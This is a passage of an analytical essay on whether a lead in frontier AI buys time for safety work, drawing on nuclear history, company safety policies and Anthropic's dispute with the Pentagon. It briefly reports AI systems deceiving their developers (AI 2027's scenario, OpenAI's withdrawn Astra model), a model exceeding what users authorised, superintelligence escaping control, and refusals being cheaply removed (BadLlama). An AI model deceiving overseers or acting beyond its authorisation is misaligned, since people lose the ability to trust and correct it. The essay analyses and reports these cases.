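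In practice the leader gets less. The rival may gain some months (*G*) in the meantime, perhaps by stealing the leader's work or buying more chips. The leader also can't measure its lead exactly, so it will want to keep a margin (*M*). What remains is the buffer:

buffer = *L* − *G* − *M*.

In an invented example, a country that is seven months ahead, loses one month to a faster rival and keeps two in reserve has four months for safety work. A company that is three months ahead, loses half a month and keeps one in reserve has six weeks. The company has less time because its nearest rival is usually another American company, not a Chinese one. *G* can also be negative, because Chinese companies save so much time by copying American releases that they might slow down if American companies released nothing new.

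The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He worried that competing projects would rush and neglect the problem of controlling what they built, and he thought a project with a comfortable lead would feel less pressure to do so. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the argument more directly in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series calling for an American sprint. He wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. He thought a two-year lead would leave room for this but a two-month lead would leave none. By that standard, a six-month lead is much closer to having no room.

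*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, turns the argument into a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, and the Chinese government has stolen one of OpenBrain's earlier models. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using the system, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and replaces the system with models whose reasoning people can read. The two-month lead is still not enough, and the US government has to give OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors to keep it ahead. The scenario is unusually clear about how much has to go right for a buffer to work, though a story can't show that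 one would.

The leader needs to know how far ahead it is, which is hard when rivals have models that nobody outside has tested. It also has to recognise when to slow down. If it slows down too early, it uses up its lead studying models too weak for it to learn much from. If it waits too long, the dangerous model is already running. Finally, it has to give up an advantage it worked very hard to get. Because a lead can be used only once, the leader will always have a reason to save it for a more dangerous moment.

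### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949, and some of its leaders wanted to use that four-year lead to bring the bomb under control.

In September 1945, Henry Stimson, the outgoing Secretary of War, proposed that the United States approach Moscow directly and offer to stop work on the bomb if the Soviets and the British did the same. President Truman's cabinet split over the idea, and Truman preferred to work through the new United Nations.

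Early in 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked a group of advisers for a plan for international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal led the group, and Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published that March, proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. The report rejected a ban on the bomb enforced by inspectors, because a country could run reactors for peaceful purposes and then switch to weapons, and inspectors would have to police plants the country was allowed to own. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and have time to respond.

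Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added guaranteed punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could use its veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, though only the United States had any, and discuss controls afterwards.

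Each side thus wanted the other to take the first risk. Truman wrote to Baruch that July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm themselves. That month the US Navy staged two atomic tests in the Pacific. In August Congress forbade the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, which helped to develop the bomb. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The American stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949, according to figures the government later released.

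Stalin would probably have refused any version of the plan, because he was not going to let foreigners run mines and factories all over the Soviet Union. It is therefore unfair to blame the Americans alone for its failure. They also showed some restraint. They did not use their monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, and Truman kept the bombs in civilian custody even when the armed forces asked for them during the Berlin crisis of 1948.

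But the plan required the United States to give up nothing unless the Soviets agreed to it. When they did not, the government used the rest of its lead to build more bombs. It also overestimated how long that lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need as much as twenty years to build a bomb, and even the CIA's gloomier forecasts put the first Soviet bomb later than it came. A government that believes it has plenty of time is unlikely to make a painful concession early.

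The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers. The United States gave up some of its own security whenever it held back, because a bomb mainly endangers the people it is aimed at. A misaligned model also endangers its owner, so a leader in AI has a selfish reason to spend time on alignment that Truman did not have for giving up bombs. But the leader has no comparable reason to limit its own power over others, and the nuclear precedent is discouraging on that point.

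### How safety policies spread

A leader may also be able to change how its rivals behave, as Amodei hopes to do through a "race to the top." He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Many of Anthropic's recruits say they joined because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

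The best example is the frontier safety policy, a document setting out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what safeguards they require. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework that December, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to adopt such a policy in May 2024, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests models, now lists twelve companies with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI.

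The policies resemble one another closely enough that imitation must explain some of their spread. But governments also pushed companies to publish them, almost from the beginning. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, about six weeks after Anthropic's appeared. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to produce such documents by the following one, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published theirs in the first half of that month, which would be unlikely if they were only following a good example.

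The companies' own accounts of their motives are less helpful. Before the Paris meeting, OpenAI (2025) listed its framework as progress on its promises at Bletchley and Seoul, although it had published the framework five months before the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind (2025) also tied its revised framework to the Seoul commitments. The timing suggests that Anthropic's example mattered most for OpenAI, and the summit deadline for most of the later companies. The two influences reinforced each other. Governments modelled the form of the promise on what companies were already doing, and GovAI notes that company policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI now has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, in addition to its older policy, that covers what the European law requires.

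Anthropic was not leading when this started. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model in the world. Part of the idea for the policy came from ARC Evals, as METR was then called, which had no frontier model at all. This supports Amodei's remark that the race to the top works to some extent from behind. It fits much less well with Anthropic's comment in the autumn of 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included that comment in a list of complaints about the company. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the list with Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the comment better, but he still maintains that the method is "hugely more effective" at the frontier, a lesson he says he has learned repeatedly. He may be right, but the case with the most public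 evidence doesn't show it.

### Clauses about rivals

Frontier safety policies are supposed to prevent a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because the others do. But all three leading American companies have policies that let them do less if their competitors do less.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* ordinarily bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark,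 president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework because its models were reaching thresholds it had first set in 2023.

Google DeepMind takes rivals into account in its ordinary risk assessments. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that some protections help society only if all relevant developers adopt them. When the company decides whether a model that could help with weapons or hacking is safe enough to release, it considers what else is publicly available. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other models are as capable and have few safeguards. It can also accept the same level of security against theft that others provide for similar models.

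This is reasonable for misuse, since a criminal who can't get help from one model will use another. It doesn't work for misalignment, because an uncontrollable system is no safer when another one already exists. Google DeepMind seems to recognise the difference. For models that can automate AI research, it doesn't list competitors' release safeguards as something to consider, although it still compares levels of security.

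Anthropic has changed the most. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe. In an October 2024 footnote, it added that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added its clause six months later, so if companies copied one another's promises, they may have copied the exceptions too.

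Anthropic's other commitments have also proved easy to revise. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of danger, including the tests that would warn of it, by the time it reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025 without having fully defined the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later version had changed how the levels worked.

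In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause even if competitors did not. One executive told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the most careless would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no company's safety commitments could be trusted.

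The new policy contains a promise very close to the buffer argument. It covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a comparable cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises that if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them, and wait until it can do so.

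Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that worries people most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Still, the policy makes it harder for Anthropic to invoke competition quietly. If it relies heavily on the claim that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve, and it must publish its comparison with those rivals.

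A company's conditional promise can be better than an unconditional one that it will drop under pressure. If each company agrees to be careful as long as the others are, all of them can stay careful. But one reckless release then gives every other company a reason to be less careful. Since the companies can't see much of what happens inside one another, a mistaken belief that a rival is being reckless could have the same effect.

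### Leads that companies have given up

Anthropic has held back strong models at least twice. In the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and started the commercial race, Anthropic had a first version of Claude, which it used for safety research. It began offering Claude to customers in 2023, after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

The second time was in 2026. Amodei says that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. Meanwhile, it let selected organisations use them to find and repair weaknesses in their software. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing this. It is the clearest example so far of a company using a lead for safety, and it benefited other people's computer systems as well as Anthropic's own.

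Amodei attributes the June date to stronger safeguards against hacking, which were ready by then. That month, the commentator Alberto wrote in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* that Anthropic was planning to release Mythos now that OpenAI had better public models. Both explanations may be true. If competition did influence the date, events went as supporters of the buffer argument expect, but a rival also helped determine when the careful period ended.

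OpenAI has since held back from a weaker position. In the autumn of 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic had a clear edge among the most capable models at the time. OpenAI had also paused some training in August, after the Hugging Face incident and signs that its Astra models might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now describes these decisions as pacing. Sam Altman said that cancelling the model was a normal decision, because it would not have been good for users. That makes the cancellation less of a sacrifice, but it still shows that a company can hold back without being in the lead.

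Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic return the favour by releasing no new model of its two largest kinds until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or somebody else caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Three weeks later Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. He called this a substantial delay in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic was three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some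 senior technical leaders.

Outsiders have no good way to check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would spend the time refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a fake pause. *Same Song, New Ticker* has better evidence that the delay is real, because it reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its November share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Even so, the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough, and its products went on sale as usual in the meantime.

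Amodei's claim that being ahead speeds up the whole field is easier to believe because it goes against his own interest. A better model shows competitors what is possible, attracts investors to the industry and gives followers more to copy. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing others into both. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because even the best safety practices are far from adequate. His conclusion depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If careful engineering is enough, as Amodei believes, better safety practices across the industry could be worth some lost time.

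Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much Anthropic's years near the front have sped up the arrival of dangerous models. If the speedup is three months, a six-week delay would make up for at most half of it, and only if the other companies waited too.

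## Asking who would control deployment

A careful developer's lead makes the world safer only if careful people also decide how others use its models. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether inside a company, with customers or in the armed forces. People who argue for leading often assume that whoever builds the best AI will control its deployment, but others expect that someone else will control it or that nobody will.

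Anthropic acts on the view that developers have real influence over how AI is deployed. A developer chooses what to train a model to refuse, whom to sell it to and on what terms. If those choices made no difference, Anthropic would have much less reason to bet on staying at the frontier.

President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, think the elected government decides how AI is deployed, at least where national security is involved. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would take charge of developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave that work to a start-up.

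Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued the same year that American companies could not keep their models from China by refusing to publish them, because a spy can carry a stolen model on a small drive. On that view, the technology spreads even if its makers try to contain it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue more pessimistically in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with present methods would escape its makers' control and so serve neither the company nor the country that built it.

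These views conflict less than they seem to, because each can be true at a different time. When a company finishes a model, it alone decides what to do next. A government may then overrule it, and within months a rival may publish a similar one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe systems more capable than any now on sale.

### The scientists who built the bomb

Some Manhattan Project scientists tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In the spring of 1945, Leo Szilard, whose warning had helped start the project, took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* recounts that his attempt failed.

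Szilard then joined a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, under the physicist James Franck. On 11 June it completed the paper usually known as the Franck Report, the Manhattan Project Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945). The committee argued that scientists abroad already knew the basic physics, so the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. Once the Americans revealed it, an arms race would follow unless countries agreed on international control. A surprise attack on Japan would make such an agreement harder to reach. The committee therefore proposed first showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place. It wanted the government to treat the bomb's use as "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Vaynman 2005).

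The committee also valued a lead. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), they wrote that if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay the start of the race "as long as possible" to increase its head start. They thought using the bomb would shorten the American lead by showing everyone else that a bomb was possible.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, and he left it with an assistant, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, added a note objecting that Franck's committee had not considered the lives a quick end to the war might save. Compton also sat with Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence on a panel of scientists that advised the government. The panel disagreed with Franck and concluded that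 no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*). On 21 June the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, confirmed its earlier recommendation to use it (Wikipedia's *Franck Report*).

The panel had a reasonable case, because a demonstration might have failed or left Japan's generals unmoved, and the United States would have only a couple of bombs by early August.

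Szilard tried once more, with a petition to Truman dated 17 July that 69 colleagues also signed. They asked the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibility. Many others at the laboratory shared their caution. In a poll of 150 scientists there that month, only 15% chose using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46%, favoured a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, though some may have understood that to include bombing a city.

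Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and General Groves, who ran the project, held on to it. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, a week after the Air Force received its orders, and Truman never saw it.

Truman had the authority to decide, and he approved the attack on the advice of Stimson and the Interim Committee. But officers under Groves had been choosing targets since the spring, and Groves later described Truman's role as not interfering with existing plans. Officials had chosen the scientists they listened to, and those scientists agreed with them. The other scientists gained expertise and a sense of responsibility from building the bomb, but no power over its use.

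### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Unlike the Chicago scientists, Anthropic owned what it had built and could argue in public and go to court. Its dispute with the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, is therefore a better test of what a leading company can refuse.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic passed an 18-month security review and in July 2025 won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin also found that Anthropic could not enforce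 these limits itself, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

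Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until the afternoon of the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk to national security, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

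Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. "WE will decide the fate of our Country," he wrote. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Anthropic received the formal designation, made under two separate laws, on 4 March. That same day the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

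Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found no evidence for the original fear that Anthropic might secretly access a deployed model. But she stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

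In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority did not question Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also held that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would train a future Claude to refuse military tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation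 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reasoning could apply to any AI company, because every developer shapes its model's behaviour during training and so could in principle "manipulate" it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the decision makes it easier for the government to act against contractors it dislikes.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while other agencies may use it. On 20 November Michael said the company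 was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader list than the two limits in Lin's order.

### What refusing achieved

Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the uses it objected to. The Pentagon signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. OpenAI says its own contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those limits are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order on "any lawful use", unless the Pentagon regards them as repeating what the law already forbids. In an internal memo written the day the talks collapsed, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".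 If he was right, the military moved to a supplier with weaker limits, but if OpenAI's terms are as restrictive as it says, Anthropic's two limits still apply under OpenAI's contracts.

Having a very good model did make Anthropic harder to replace. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, and the Pentagon used Claude throughout the operations that followed. Palantir, a defence technology company, had built Claude into Maven, the Pentagon's main system for organising intelligence. The Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude only on 5 October, more than a month after its own deadline (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).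 He has an interest in saying so, but even if the change was painful, it took only seven months.

Anthropic could not control or even observe what the military did with Claude in the meantime. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* describes an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 123 children by Bloomberg's count. Bloomberg reported that military staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI, a claim Sankar disputes. Amodei said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike.

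Refusing also cost Anthropic less than it had feared. It told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, but in November it raised about $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Anthropic has enough civilian customers to afford losing the Pentagon, unlike a start-up that depends on defence contracts. Anthropic could also turn to independent courts, whereas a Chinese company could hardly expect to win a similar case against its own government. This is a fair reason to prefer that American companies lead.

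### Restricted release: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had more control over Claude Mythos Preview because it could decide who received the model. Mythos is very good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps both people who repair systems and people who attack them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos for defence. It had briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company had access, and it later gave government partners access too.

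According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos that month despite the dispute, and Amodei had what Anthropic called productive talks at the White House. Michael described Mythos in May as "a separate national security moment". This is the best evidence from the dispute that being ahead brings influence, because officials who had called Anthropic untrustworthy still wanted a model that only Anthropic had.

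Anthropic had lost that exclusive position by June, when it put a model of the same class on general sale and OpenAI reportedly had better ones. Open-weight models usually lag four to seven months behind in hacking. At that rate, one as capable of hacking as Mythos would be available for anyone to download between August and November 2026, or somewhat later if Mythos was an unusually large advance. Anthropic therefore controlled who could use this ability first, but only for a few months.

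### How open-weight release removes control

A company that runs a model on its own computers handles every request, so it can watch for dangerous ones, refuse them, close a customer's account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't monitor or recall the copies other people run.

Other people can also remove the refusals that a developer trains into a model. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had removed most of them from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 by training it a little further. Licences are no more reliable. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military assistant on an earlier Llama model. Meta said the researchers had no permission, but it could do little else.

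Publishing weights gives control to whoever runs the model, which is why some governments like it. Sankar says the Pentagon's replacements for Claude include open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and he thinks institutions should be able to keep the weights when they need to. An army with its own copy can retrain it without the developer's consent. President Xi Jinping has also urged countries to embrace open-source AI, according to Gulf News. If Chinese companies took the lead and kept publishing their best models, Beijing would have less control over foreign users than American officials fear, although the developers would still choose what the models learned.

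Even a leader that keeps its own weights private loses control over a given ability once somebody else releases an open model that can do the same, because the leader's rules bind only people who have no good alternative.

### Ding's argument about adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it most widely, even if another country invented it or dominated the new industry. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, can improve almost every industry, but they raise a country's productivity only slowly, as businesses reorganise and workers learn to use them. Ding therefore thinks people are wrong to focus on who invents a technology first.

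Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and had better scientists, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another. It trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, which he thinks mattered more than a few brilliant laboratories. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. But the United States adopted computers more widely and trained far more people to program them.

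Ding applies the same reasoning to China in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023). He argues that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, so measures of its research exaggerate its strength. The Chinese government seems to have noticed the problem, since its AI Plus policy is mostly about adoption. If Ding is right, an American government that wanted lasting influence would achieve more by training engineers and helping ordinary businesses use AI than by getting a few months further ahead in frontier AI.

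The Pentagon's trouble removing Claude fits his account. A model is useful to an army only after people have connected it to data and learned to work with it. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such tools are "not just plug and play".

But Ding's theory explains economic power over decades, and it fits some uses of AI much better than others. A country does not need to reorganise its economy to use a new hacking tool, and the United States needed only two atomic bombs to destroy two cities. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because AI agents can do some of the work of adapting a business to AI. Ding's argument is a strong answer to the claim that falling a few months behind means losing everything, but a much weaker answer to the fear that one dangerous ability could fall into the wrong hands.

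### Three proposals for government control

The Claude dispute concerned what the government could do with a company's model. Members of Congress are also considering when the government could stop a company from releasing a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. States could keep stricter laws.

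| Proposal | Who is behind it | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability when models harm third parties in ways the developer did not intend |

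The FRONTIER Act would leave developers with the most freedom. A regulator could block a dangerous model, but without binding standards a company would find it harder to predict what counts as dangerous and easier to dispute the decision. Under the MONITOR Act a company would have to wait for permission, so a model would stay unreleased during any delay. But approval before release does little about the dangers a model poses while it is still inside the company, and Anthropic had Mythos-class models for about two months before it let outsiders use any of them.

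The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control and the earliest warning. Evaluators inside a company could examine a model before it was ready to sell, and a limit on growth could affect what the company built. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, about three times as long as America's present lead over China. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would begin in the middle of 2028.

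No American regulator could block a model that a company in Beijing had published, so an American law would control the most capable systems only while American companies were building them. That is a good argument for leading. Critics of state control also have a good argument, because a regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to the president, and Lin found that this administration had already punished one AI company for what it said. Whether stronger federal powers would make AI safer depends partly on whether courts could stop a president from using them to punish companies for what they say, and partly on whether Congress limits what the government itself may do with AI. OpenAI says it would support legislation on the most dangerous military uses.

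## Asking what those behind can still do

Most governments are already behind in AI, as the US government fears being, because the companies that build the most capable models are abroad. If safety requires leading, these governments can do nothing useful except try to catch up. The history of nuclear weapons is a good test of that claim, since many countries without the bomb wanted a say over it.

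### Britain after 1945

Britain began as a partner in developing the atomic bomb. In August 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt merged their countries' projects and agreed that neither would use the weapon against anyone else without the other's consent. A year later Roosevelt promised that cooperation would continue after the war. He died in April 1945. When a British field marshal brought up the promise that June, the Americans could not find their copy.

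The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* ended the partnership that August. It banned exchanges with other countries on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed secret data to help a foreign country faced up to 20 years in prison. If they meant to harm the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. While Congress was debating the law, the British arrested one of their own physicists, Alan Nunn May, for spying for the Soviets.

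American officials also acted out of self-interest, according to British government historians in *What's the Context?* (2022). British scientists were coming home from the Manhattan Project with what they had learned, which made Britain the next most likely country to build a bomb, and the officials saw no benefit to the United States in helping it.

Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a British bomb whatever it cost, with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". According to a fuller version of the remark in Weapons and Warfare, the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had just lectured him, and he did not want any later foreign secretary to be "talked at" in the same way. The wording comes from an official who recalled it on television in 1982, and the minutes of the decisive meeting record Bevin's views in more measured language. On 8 January 1947 a small group of ministers approved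 the project. The ministers in charge of spending did not attend, and Britain could not afford the project. But NATO would not exist for another two years, and the United States had not promised to defend Britain with its bombs.

In the meantime, Britain could bargain with the uranium ore it was storing from the Belgian Congo, which the Americans needed for their weapons. In January 1948 it gave them the ore in return for some technical information, and gave up what remained of its right to be consulted before the United States used a bomb. When Truman said in November 1950 that he was considering using the bomb in Korea, Clement Attlee, the prime minister, flew to Washington. Truman told him he hoped using the bomb would never be necessary and promised to keep him informed.

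Britain's first atomic test, in October 1952, did little to restore cooperation with the United States. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb a month later, and one congressman compared an exchange with Britain to trading a horse for a rabbit. Cooperation returned only after the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957 and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb that November. In July 1958 the US Congress (1958) allowed the president to supply parts and material for atomic weapons, but only to a country that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", and only Britain qualified.

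At a meeting that August, the Americans described nine of their bomb designs and the British seven. The US Atomic Energy Commission reported that some British advances would be useful to the United States, and a British scientist reckoned that his side had gained two years. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the House of Commons that American law still ruled out the transfer of complete weapons, as the UK Parliament's *United Kingdom and USA atomic energy* records.

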